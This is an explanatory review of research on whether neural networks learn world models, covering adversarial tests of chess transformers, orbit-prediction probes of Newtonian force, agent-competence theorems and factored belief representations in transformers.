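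Researchers trained 24 transformers on chess, using six sets of games and four training objectives. The networks with large training sets chose legal moves in 99.75% to 99.98% of positions from games they had not trained on. An adversary then played white against each network, making only legal moves. At every turn, the strongest version of the adversary tried every legal move and chose the one after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

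None of the 24 networks was sound. Starting from 1,000 openings taken from the training games, the adversary forced an illegal move in at least 97% of games against every network trained on random games. The network trained to predict the next move in 16 million human games from the website Lichess failed in only about 38%. But when Balogh and Jelasity started from random legal openings, its failure rate rose to 67% after ten moves by each player, 79% after twenty and 86% after thirty. They suggest that the network had seemed sounder because its moves led games back towards familiar positions. Many of the networks, especially those trained to predict all the legal moves at once, also failed abruptly after about 150 moves, the length of the longest training games. The rules of chess don't change at that point, so these networks' predictions must have depended on something besides the board.

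In chess, the board decoded by a linear probe had surprisingly little connection with the network's choice of move. One version of the adversary tried to make the decoded board as inaccurate as possible, but it was often less effective than random play at provoking illegal moves. For the networks with large training sets, only 2% to 19% of the illegal moves it provoked would have been legal on the decoded board. The rest were illegal on that board too, so the activations contained enough information to rule them out. Training a network to report the board in addition to predicting moves made almost no difference to soundness.

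These results seem to conflict with the Othello-GPT experiments, in which editing the represented board changed the predicted moves. One possible explanation is that the network used a representation of the board in earlier layers, where Balogh and Jelasity did not test for it. They read the board from the last layer, after the network had finished nearly all of its computation.

### Whether failure shows that a model is missing

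*Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models*, a 2025 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that anyone who concludes from such failures that a network lacks a robust world model must either examine its internals or give reasons to think the test drew out everything the network can do. A language model might represent a seating plan correctly and still answer badly because of how the question is worded. This can happen, since worked demonstrations improved the Qwen3 models' answers about hidden grids without making the grids any easier to decode.

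The objection is weaker for the taxi networks. Their only task is to continue a route, and the tests use the same task, though sometimes with unusual histories. A correct map that did not influence the routes would not count as a world model either.

Researchers can check how much the wording matters for language models. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) compared 517 people with five of that year's leading reasoning models on 43 small interactive grid worlds. Participants explored each world and then had to predict hidden parts of it, detect a change in its rules or plan a route to a goal. The models' scores varied with the prompt wording, but people did much better than the models whichever wording was tested. Better prompts might still have narrowed the gap, so the result only weakens the objection.

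### States that a model may safely merge

The Myhill-Nerode definition separates two states if even one continuation is valid after one state but not the other. A model built for a particular job may not need to make every such distinction. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dust can treat a red carpet and a blue one as the same if colour affects neither the dust nor the robot's movement. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues more generally that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose.

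Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a definition. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and a value function v assigns each state an estimate of the future reward from it. An agent can improve its estimates with the update

T_π[v](s) = E[r(s, A) + γv(S′)].

Each update sets a state's estimated value to the expected reward for the next action plus the following state's estimated value multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and value functions if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in the set. An agent that plans using only those policies and functions would do equally well with either model, even if one merges states that the other separates.

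How much a model can safely leave out depends on how many policies and value functions it has to work for. In an environment with 10 states, 2 actions and known rewards, the probabilities of moving between states involve 180 free numbers. Grimm and colleagues prove that with m independent policies and k independent value functions, the set of equivalent models has at most 10 × (20 − mk) dimensions. With two policies, five value functions leave up to 100 dimensions free, and ten leave only the true model.

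Leaving out information can also improve performance when a model's capacity is limited. Grimm and colleagues trained small models either to predict the next state or to be value equivalent, then used each to plan in simple tasks such as moving between four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, and their advantage was clearest when capacity was most limited. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) similarly reports that ranking video-generation models by image quality gives a different order from ranking them by usefulness for action.

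Merging states can cause problems if the task later changes. If the vacuum cleaner's owner tells it to clean only the red carpet, a model that merged the two colours can't tell which carpet is red. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) measured how much a model leaves out when it is trained on a narrow target. The environment had four hidden quantities that mattered for the task, along with a prominent distraction. A model trained to predict a single value retained little of the four quantities, with an R² of 0.10, compared with 0.765 for a model trained to predict all four. As the number of independent values used in training rose from one to four, the number of quantities the model represented rose to match. However, a narrow reward does not always cause this loss. When the quantities were plainly visible in each image, the model still learned them by reconstructing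 the images.

### What a competent agent's behaviour reveals

If more varied uses leave fewer acceptable models, an agent that can pursue almost any goal should be left with very few. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem of this kind. The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities of what follows each action never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the state directly and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

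The agent's goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, n. The agent has failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each goal up to that depth is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some next state. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

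|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a transition with probability 0.7 and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 0.07 at a depth of 101 and 0.03 at a depth of 401.

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can step left, press the button 100 times, and succeed if the door opens at most k times, or it can step right, press the button 100 times, and succeed if the door opens more than k times. A competent agent steps right when k is 50 and left when k is 90. We vary k to find where the agent switches, which will be near 70, and divide by 100 to estimate the probability. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly near the switching point, where the two bets are almost equally good, so a higher failure rate makes the estimate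 less exact.

The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if the agent is optimal. A competent agent also need not know much about rare events, since the error can be large relative to P when P is small. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, their method also worked for agents that failed completely at some goals, provided the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that sometimes choose at random and to environments that the agent sees only in part.

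Richens and colleagues use "world model" for any sufficiently accurate approximation of the transition probabilities. They prove that an observer could recover one from the agent's behaviour. The theorem does not constrain how the agent's activations are organised, since any two networks that make the same choices yield the same estimates. They also state that they have not shown that the agent uses the model, for example to plan.

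The original theorem also leaves out part of the problem of telling states apart, because it assumes the agent observes the state directly and doesn't have to infer it from a history. It concerns new goals in an unchanged environment. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge, including which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. The transition probabilities usually don't determine the direction of causation.

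### Training agents to predict their environment

The theorem implies that broadly competent agents must have information about their environment, but not that giving an agent better predictions will make it more competent. In September 2026, Che, Yan and colleagues tested whether it does in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator.

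They trained one copy of the model to predict what it would observe after each action, with a reward for predictions close to the true observation. A second copy got its reward for matching a real observation taken from some other moment. For a third copy, a coin flip determined the reward. The table gives the results when the simulator supplied a list of possible actions:

| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Success at least once in 64 attempts |
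|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Random reward | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on mismatched observations made the model's predictions much worse but tripled its success rate. Training on true observations raised single-attempt success by 25.8 percentage points, but only 2.8 of those points depended on the observations being the right ones. When the model had to write its own actions without a list, training on true observations led to a lower success rate (9.0%) than training on mismatched ones (14.5%). All the trained copies considered more alternative actions and got stuck in loops less often, which probably explains much of the improvement.

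The audit therefore gives little support to the idea that better prediction improves action, at least for this model and this kind of training. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because these agents still failed most of their attempts and were far from general competence. Che and colleagues cite one result that supports the idea, from a 2025 study of Rubik's cubes by Gupta and colleagues. Training a network to predict the true state of the cube made that state easier to decode from its activations, and networks from which the state was easier to decode gained more from later training by reward.

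## Predicting orbits without learning gravity

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and astronomers could use his rules to predict a planet's position without knowing what made it move. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also applied to problems Kepler's rules could not address. A network that predicts orbits accurately might have learned only the shapes of the paths, or it might represent the forces behind them. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about which happens, and much of the disagreement is about how to find out.

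### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proposed training a network a little further on a new task and observing how it extrapolates. Many rules fit any small set of examples, so every learner must favour some over others, a tendency called its inductive bias. If a network has learned that the state of the world is what matters, it should favour rules that depend on the state. Unlike the compression and distinction tests on taxi routes, which kept the network's weights fixed, this probe changes them.

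The experimenter first postulates a world model, which is a function φ that assigns each input x a state φ(x). The next step is to invent a small dataset in which the label depends only on the state, fine-tune a copy of the network on it, and record the copy's predictions for other inputs. The experimenter then repeats this with many invented datasets, starting each time from the original network. There is often no single right answer for the other inputs, because the examples may leave the labels of some states open. The probe therefore compares predictions for pairs of inputs. When there are finitely many states and only two labels, it gives two scores:

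- respecting state: the probability that m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′)
- distinguishing state: the probability that m(x) ≠ m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′).

Here m is a fine-tuned copy, and the probabilities are averages over datasets and pairs.

The car park with three spaces gives an example with four inputs. Two of the records below leave one car in the car park and two leave two cars. Suppose four fine-tuned copies make these predictions:

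| Copy | "in" (1 car) | "in, in, out" (1 car) | "in, in" (2 cars) | "in, in, in, out" (2 cars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each copy has two pairs of records with the same state. The predictions agree in seven of these eight pairs, so the score for respecting state is 0.875. The one failure is in copy C, which gives different labels to two records that both mean one car. The predictions differ in ten of the sixteen pairs with different states, so the score for distinguishing state is 0.625. Copy D's predictions may not be wrong, since random labels give two states the same label half the time. Even a perfect learner would average only about 0.5 for distinguishing state. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

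The test for continuous quantities, such as position and speed, compares the fine-tuned copies with an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state. If the oracle makes similar predictions for two inputs, the copies should too.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They divided each axis of the map into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position from the positions so far. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. When it forecast 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet doesn't move.

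In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the transformer on 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of this state. These copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

They then tested the force itself. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its star is

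F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They fine-tuned the transformer on our own solar system, with the correct force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the other points were poor. An oracle that looked up the two labelled points with the most similar true states predicted the forces well, so the labels were sufficient for a learner that used the state.

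In a larger experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in 9,000 simulated systems. They then applied symbolic regression to five samples of its predictions, using an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Each sample gave a different formula, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. Symbolic regression on the oracle's predictions gave the correct law all five times.

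A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so the network could not have inferred the mass from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two labelled points from every test system in the fine-tuning data. Within a system only the distance changes, so two labels are more than enough to determine the rest of the formula. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

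Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the forces it predicts are wrong. One fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and a search for a formula may give a different answer each time when no short formula fits well. The search gave consistent results for the oracle, but this shows only that it is stable when the predictions follow a simple law.

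### Lattices, Othello and transfer

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to Othello and to a lattice, which here is a line of up to five positions along which a walker moves left, moves right or stays put. They compared a transformer with four networks that read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward: an RNN, an LSTM and two versions of a newer design called Mamba. After training, the top prediction was legal every time on the five-position lattice and more than 99% of the time in Othello. The probe scores were much lower:

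| Network | Lattice, respecting | Lattice, distinguishing | Othello, respecting | Othello, distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Scores on the lattice fell as the number of positions rose from two to five. The transformer did worse than the other networks throughout, possibly because the others can carry the current position forward from one move to the next.

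The fine-tuned networks were more likely to treat two different Othello boards alike when both allowed exactly the same next moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba networks to report the whole board, the reported board was often wrong but still gave the correct set of legal moves. The networks were trained to predict the next move, so it makes sense that they would mostly learn what affects it.

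If the probe measures something useful, networks with better scores should also learn new tasks about the board more accurately. Vafa and colleagues tested three tasks: predicting whether there are more black or white discs, whether black has more discs in the top or the bottom half, and whether black has more discs along the edges. Pretraining on Othello games raised the transformer's accuracy on the first task from 75.4% to 95.6%, but its probe scores didn't improve. Its score for respecting state was 0.71 without pretraining and 0.70 with it, and its score for distinguishing state fell from 0.84 to 0.62.

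Vafa and colleagues divide the score for respecting state by one minus the score for distinguishing state. They report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between this ratio and accuracy on the three tasks, and conclude that networks with a better inductive bias transfer better. But they give the correlations without signs. Recalculating them from the published scores of all ten networks, five with earlier training and five without, gives almost exactly the same sizes but with negative signs, so a higher ratio went with lower accuracy. An RNN without earlier training strongly influences this result, because it scored 0.99 for distinguishing state and transferred badly. Taken alone, the score for respecting state correlates positively with accuracy, at about 0.5 to 0.8. The link between the probe and transfer is therefore much less certain than Vafa and colleagues suggest.

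### Bins, noise and memory

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to how the transformer received its data. Each of the 7,000 bins on an axis starts with its own random list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so the embeddings of neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than those of distant ones. The network has to learn from examples which bins are close together, and it needs accurate distances to compute an inverse-square force.

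Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes to the embeddings of the original network and recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. In the recovered map, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. The network must have encoded more precise information somewhere, since it predicted positions almost perfectly. They accept that it might store the map nonlinearly, which their linear probes would miss.

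They studied the effect of the bins in a simpler world, where a point moves back and forth along a line in a sine wave. With D training tokens and V bins, the error of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33).

Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−1.15), a 55% reduction. Halving the number of bins multiplies it by 2^(−1.33), a 60% reduction. If both the data and the number of bins double, the error rises by about 13%, so the data must grow faster than the number of bins to keep the error from rising. Making the embeddings longer than about eight numbers barely helped.

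Liu and colleagues fitted this formula to networks with 64 to 1,024 bins and at most about 100,000 tokens, and it does not hold far beyond that range. For the original orbit experiment, which used 20 billion tokens and 7,000 bins, the formula gives an error of about one ten-millionth, but the actual error was 0.14. The orbits are a different dataset, but the improvement also slowed markedly in the sine-wave world when Liu and colleagues used 7,000 bins and up to 100 million tokens. Reducing the number of bins to 128 helped much more than adding data, though bins that are too wide make the predictions themselves less precise.

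The problem disappears if the network receives coordinates as ordinary numbers, because nearby positions then have nearby inputs. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues explain that a network forecasting many steps ahead must use its own predictions as inputs, and small errors grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Bins limit this growth because each prediction must be one of a fixed set of positions. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the past positions during training but kept the correct next position as the target, so the network learned to recover from imperfect inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate forecasts than bins at every training set size they tried.

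This still didn't produce a precise representation of force. The deciding factor was how many past positions the network could see. For a short time step Δt, Newton's mechanics gives approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The two latest positions determine everything except the acceleration, so a network that sees only those two has to compute something equivalent to it. A network that sees 100 positions has another option, which is to fit an ellipse to all of them and continue along it.

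Linear probes found this difference in the activations:

| Positions visible to the network | Force, R² | Shape of the ellipse, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Networks with intermediate contexts fell between these extremes. Because the orbits were the same, this is good evidence that an architectural choice changed what the network represents. The networks with longer contexts forecast better, probably because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. The results therefore aren't evidence that representing force makes predictions more accurate. Liu and colleagues suggest that a network that represents force would do better in situations outside its training data, but they don't report testing this.

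In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the 7,000 bins and instead added physical information to the training. They trained networks to predict a planet's angular momentum as well as its next position, which improved the forecasts of its path, although the networks didn't use the extra output when forecasting. Some of their training methods also helped networks predict the direction of the force after the orbit's shape or the star's mass changed. The more elongated orbits they tested were still within the range of the training data, so this is only partly a test of extrapolation. They also found that more accurate estimates of a physical quantity did not always lead to better long forecasts.

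### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it measures

*From Kepler to Newton* treats the original network's failure as a failure to learn. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that much of the failure came from measuring the network by fine-tuning it, which changes its weights and may destroy a representation of force that was there before.

Their method, PhyIP, keeps the weights fixed and fits a single linear probe to the activations. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and compared several ways of predicting force on 50 out-of-distribution test sets. The table gives the correlation with the true force and the average percentage error:

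| Method | Correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the fixed network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

Internò and colleagues compared the network's activations before and after fine-tuning using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores the similarity of two sets of representations from 0 to 1. The score stayed close to 1 in the early layers but fell below 0.2 in the deep layers that changed most. Among the neurons whose weights had changed most, the best correlation with the planet's speed or its distance from the star dropped by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass hardly changed. The fine-tuning data contained only one star mass, and Internò and colleagues argue that such narrow data let the network lose information about motion.

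Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues tested networks that simulate a supernova but predict its next state badly. Linear probes on the frozen networks failed to recover the internal energy, and even the best had an average error of about 140%. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced this error to 18%, evidently because the network learned to predict the internal energy during the test.

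These results are a serious objection to using fine-tuning to measure what a network already represents, but they don't fully explain the original failure. Internò and colleagues fitted their probe to examples from the network's varied original training data but fine-tuned on data with a single star mass, so their comparison changed the data as well as the method. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned on one star when they used our solar system, but their 9,000 simulated systems had stars of many different masses, and the predicted forces still did not follow Newton's law.

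The linear probe's results also have limits. Its correlation for Venus was only about 0.4, and its forces for Uranus were wrong by about 70%. The best formula that symbolic regression extracted from the probe's predictions contained an inverse-square term, but also a leftover sine term. The orbit comparisons don't include a network with random weights, so they don't show how much of the result depends on training. Internò and colleagues also didn't alter the represented force to see whether the predicted orbit changed, so the network may not use that force to make its predictions.

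The two groups partly measure different things. Internò and colleagues test whether information about force is available in a trained network, and it appears to be, at least approximately. Vafa and colleagues test whether the network relies on the right state when it learns a new task, and in their experiments it did not. A network can have the information and still fail to use it when learning something new. The original result still matters to anyone who plans to fine-tune a network, even if fine-tuning itself caused the damage.

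### Whether success on new data requires the true mechanism

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes with a representation that is structurally equivalent to the mechanism behind the data. The parts and operations of such a representation correspond to those of the mechanism and preserve its relations for every possible input. If the mechanism squares its input, for example, a formula that does the same is equivalent to it, but a curve fitted to examples of squares is not, however small its error.

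Their clearest evidence comes from small networks built from ReLU units, which can only produce functions made of straight pieces. Such a network can fit x² closely between −3 and 3 by joining many short lines. Beyond 3 it continues along its last line, roughly 6x − 9. At x = 6 this gives 27 instead of 36, and the gap keeps growing. The function |x| consists of two straight lines, so a ReLU network trained on both sides of zero continues it almost perfectly. This difference arises because the network can represent |x| exactly but can only approximate x², not because it had more data for |x|.

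Rocha and colleagues apply the criterion to each output separately. An output is limited by every fitted component used to compute it. A Hamiltonian network, for example, learns a formula for energy and derives the motion from it. The equations of motion conserve the learned energy exactly, but the predicted path is only as accurate as the fitted formula.

The orbit experiments support this claim only if "generalises" means "gives exactly the right answer". The linear probe on the fixed network reached a correlation of 0.91 on out-of-distribution orbits, with an error of 24.5%. This is far better than the raw positions allow, but it does not match Newton's law. Othello-GPT is a harder case for the criterion, because its imperfect local rules still led to very few errors on boards that no legal game can reach.

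Rocha and colleagues state in advance that high accuracy on a particular test would not refute their criterion. To refute it, a fitted continuous system would have to match the mechanism exactly on a change chosen to make the system fail. This makes the criterion hard to refute and limits what it explains. It identifies when we can expect exact answers at any distance from the training data, but not how far from that data an approximate representation will remain useful.

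The experiments with different context lengths also show that what counts as "the mechanism" can depend on which conditions change. An ellipse exactly describes the path of one planet around one star, whatever the orbit's size and shape, but it fails if a third large body disturbs the orbit. Newton's law still applies in that case. However, Liu and colleagues trained the network that represents force almost perfectly with a single star mass and let it see only two positions. If the star were twice as heavy, the same two positions would lead to a different next position, and the network would have no way to detect the difference. A network with a longer context could in principle estimate the star's mass from the planet's earlier motion, but it would not need to learn this if it were trained on a single mass.

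## Representing independent parts of the world separately

A network that can't observe the state of the world directly needs a belief about it, and an ideal predictor would revise that belief after each observation. If the world has several independent parts, a network can hold one joint belief or a separate belief about each part. Separate beliefs take much less space, but in some worlds they make the predictions worse.

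### Updating a belief by hand

A hidden Markov model describes a source that is always in one of several states. At each step, the source emits a token and moves to its next state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and then starts again. The source has three hidden states. From state A it emits 0 and moves to B, from B it emits 1 and moves to C, and from C it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and moves back to A.

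An observer who knows these rules but starts watching at an unknown moment gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is 1.

- A cannot emit 1, so it contributes nothing.
- B always emits 1 and moves to C, which contributes 1/3 to C.
- C emits 1 half the time and moves to A, which contributes 1/6 to A.

The contributions add up to 1/2, and dividing by this total gives a new belief of 1/3 for A, 0 for B and 2/3 for C. If the next token is 0, the source has moved either from A to B (1/3 × 1) or from C to A (2/3 × 1/2). Both products are 1/3, so A and B now have a probability of 1/2 each.

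The general rule is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Here η and η′ are the lists of probabilities before and after the token x arrives. For each pair of states, the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probability of emitting x and moving from the first state to the second. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries.

After the tokens 1, 0, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true after 0, 1, when the observer can be certain that the source is in C. But the token after that will certainly be 0 in the second case, and has only a one in four chance of being 0 in the first. An optimal predictor therefore has to distinguish these two beliefs about the source's state even though they give the same next prediction, just as it has to tell one car from two in the car park.

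### Belief geometry in transformers

A belief about a three-state source consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The corners represent certainty about one state, and the centre represents complete uncertainty. Shai and colleagues calculated where these points should lie for a source called Mess3. In their version, the hidden state stays the same 90% of the time, and the token matches the state 85% of the time. Each token moves every point of the triangle into a smaller region inside it. Because this happens again with each new token, the beliefs that result from all possible sequences form a fractal.

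They trained a four-layer transformer to predict Mess3's next token, then fitted a linear map from its last layer's activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations closely reproduced the fractal. The result held when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the correct beliefs among the inputs, the mapped points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not simply a product of the fitting method.

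For Mess3, a network could produce much the same picture by representing only next-token probabilities. The researchers therefore trained another transformer on a source that emits two random digits and then a third, which is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. This source has 36 distinct belief states, many with identical next-token predictions. Distances between the correct beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's represented beliefs, while distances between next-token predictions accounted for only 31%. The beliefs could be read accurately only from all the layers together, probably because the last layer can discard distinctions that don't affect the next token.

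For both sources, the linear map became more accurate as the network's prediction loss fell. This is only a correlation, but theory gives a reason to expect some connection, because a recurrent network that predicts as well as possible must retain everything from the past that matters for the future. The theory doesn't require that information to be arranged linearly, however. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with weights set by hand by a researcher, which handled the three-digit source perfectly without representing its beliefs linearly. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't depend on the linear geometry, though ordinary training evidently produces it.

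These sources had at most five hidden states and three tokens. A belief about a realistic board game or a language would need far more dimensions than any layer has. A network that represents such beliefs must compress them, and one way is to represent independent parts of the world separately.

### When a belief splits into parts

A factored representation needs far fewer dimensions than a joint one, and it loses no information when the factors are conditionally independent. In 2026 Shai and colleagues expressed this as a condition on the matrices that update the belief:

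T⁽ˣ⁾ = T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₂⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ … ⊗ T_N⁽ˣ⁾.

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the next. The condition means that, for any given token, the probability of each joint move is the product of the probabilities of the separate moves. If the observer's beliefs about the factors start uncorrelated, they stay uncorrelated after every token, and the observer can update each factor's probabilities separately.

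Suppose an object is either red or blue, and either a square or a circle. The probabilities of the four combinations define a point in a tetrahedron, and beliefs that treat colour and shape as independent lie on a curved surface inside it. The probability of red and the probability of square are enough to locate a point on that surface, so a factored representation can store these beliefs in two dimensions without losing information. But many beliefs off the surface share the same two probabilities, so the representation can't distinguish them from independent ones. If the clues leave only a red square or a blue circle, it therefore loses the link between colour and shape.

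The condition still allows factors to influence each other. Suppose the colour of a traffic light affects how pedestrians behave. If every token includes both the colour and the pedestrians' behaviour, the observer knows which rule the pedestrians were following, and beliefs about the light's timer and the pedestrians' mood can stay separate. If the tokens leave out the colour, the observer has to infer it from the pedestrians' behaviour, and the two beliefs become linked.

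### Five hidden factors

Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers learn a joint or a factored representation by running five sources in parallel. Three were versions of Mess3, which each emit one of three symbols. The other two were Bloch Walks, which are based on a single quantum bit and each emit one of four symbols. Every combination of symbols had its own token, which makes 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, or 433 with the marker that starts each sequence. The network received the tokens as arbitrary numbers, which didn't show which tokens had symbols in common.

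A joint representation of the five factors would vary in 242 dimensions, while a factored one would vary in 10, two for each factor. Covering 95% of the variance in the network's activations took about 100 principal components before training and 11 after, which is close to the number predicted for a factored representation and far below the 135 predicted for a joint one. A linear map also recovered the correct beliefs about all five factors, and it became more accurate as the prediction loss fell.

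A low number of dimensions does not by itself show that each factor has its own subspace. To find these subspaces, the researchers held four factors' symbols fixed, varied the fifth, and recorded which directions of the activations changed. Taken separately, the five factors needed 14 components, while all of them together needed 12. The factors therefore shared few directions. But two subspaces can share no direction and still lie at a narrow angle, so a second test measured the angles with the score

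overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ_d) / d,

where θ₁ to θ_d are the angles between two subspaces of dimension d. The score is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if they coincide. In the two main dimensions of each factor, overlap fell markedly during training for all ten pairs.

The separation begins in the token embeddings, before the first layer. After training, the embeddings varied appreciably in only about 12 dimensions, and different dimensions sorted the tokens by the symbols of different factors. Identifying five symbols independently requires 12 dimensions, two for each three-valued symbol and three for each four-valued one.

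The main network was only 120 activations wide, too narrow for the full joint representation. A network 480 wide, which had enough room, still learned the factored representation. Longer sequences, of 33 and 101 tokens instead of 8, made little difference. Transformers also learned factored representations when each factor's behaviour depended on the symbols emitted by earlier factors, as the theory predicts.

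The result only partly held for recurrent networks. A simple recurrent network with a width of 32 needed about 10 components, but one with a width of 64 needed about 16. An LSTM was already less sharply factored at a width of 32. None of these three could have held a joint representation, so the most informative case is a simple recurrent network with a width of 256. Its activations were much closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one, but didn't match it exactly.

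These experiments are good evidence that networks can discover independent parts without labels. They provide little evidence about accuracy, because in this world the joint and factored representations allow equally good predictions. Shai and colleagues therefore also created a world in which a factored representation makes predictions less accurate than a joint one does.

### When noise links the factors

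They did so by randomly replacing some of the tokens. We can see the effect with two switches, each equally likely to be up or down. A token reports the positions of both, but half the time noise replaces it with one of the four possible tokens at random. Suppose the token says that both switches are up. The observer should give each switch a 75% chance of being up, but these two numbers do not determine the correct joint belief:

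| Positions | Correct probability | Product of the separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Both up | 0.625 | 0.5625 |
| Only the left up | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| Only the right up | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| Both down | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

If the observer then learns that the left switch is down, the token must have been noise, so the right switch is equally likely to be up or down. Separate beliefs about the two switches would still put the chance that the right one is up at 75%, because they don't include the fact that the token was either right about both switches or random about both.

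We can measure the loss with the relative entropy

D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q),

where P is the correct probability and Q is the one calculated from the separate beliefs. It is zero when the two agree, and here it is about 0.07 bits. This measures what is missing from the belief. The effect on the next prediction depends on how the world develops.

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on the five-factor source at eight levels of noise, from none to 50%. At every level, the number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance initially fell to about 10 within hundreds of training steps. With up to 5% noise, the trained networks stayed close to the noise-free result. With 10% or more, they gradually used more dimensions, and the increase was larger at higher noise levels. Even at 50%, the distribution of variance remained much closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

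Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factored representations, even where these make predictions less accurate. The early collapse supports this, because a network that represents only separate beliefs cannot predict optimally in a noisy world. The later expansion shows that the bias is not permanent. According to the researchers, the networks added dimensions to bring their loss below a threshold that depended on the noise.

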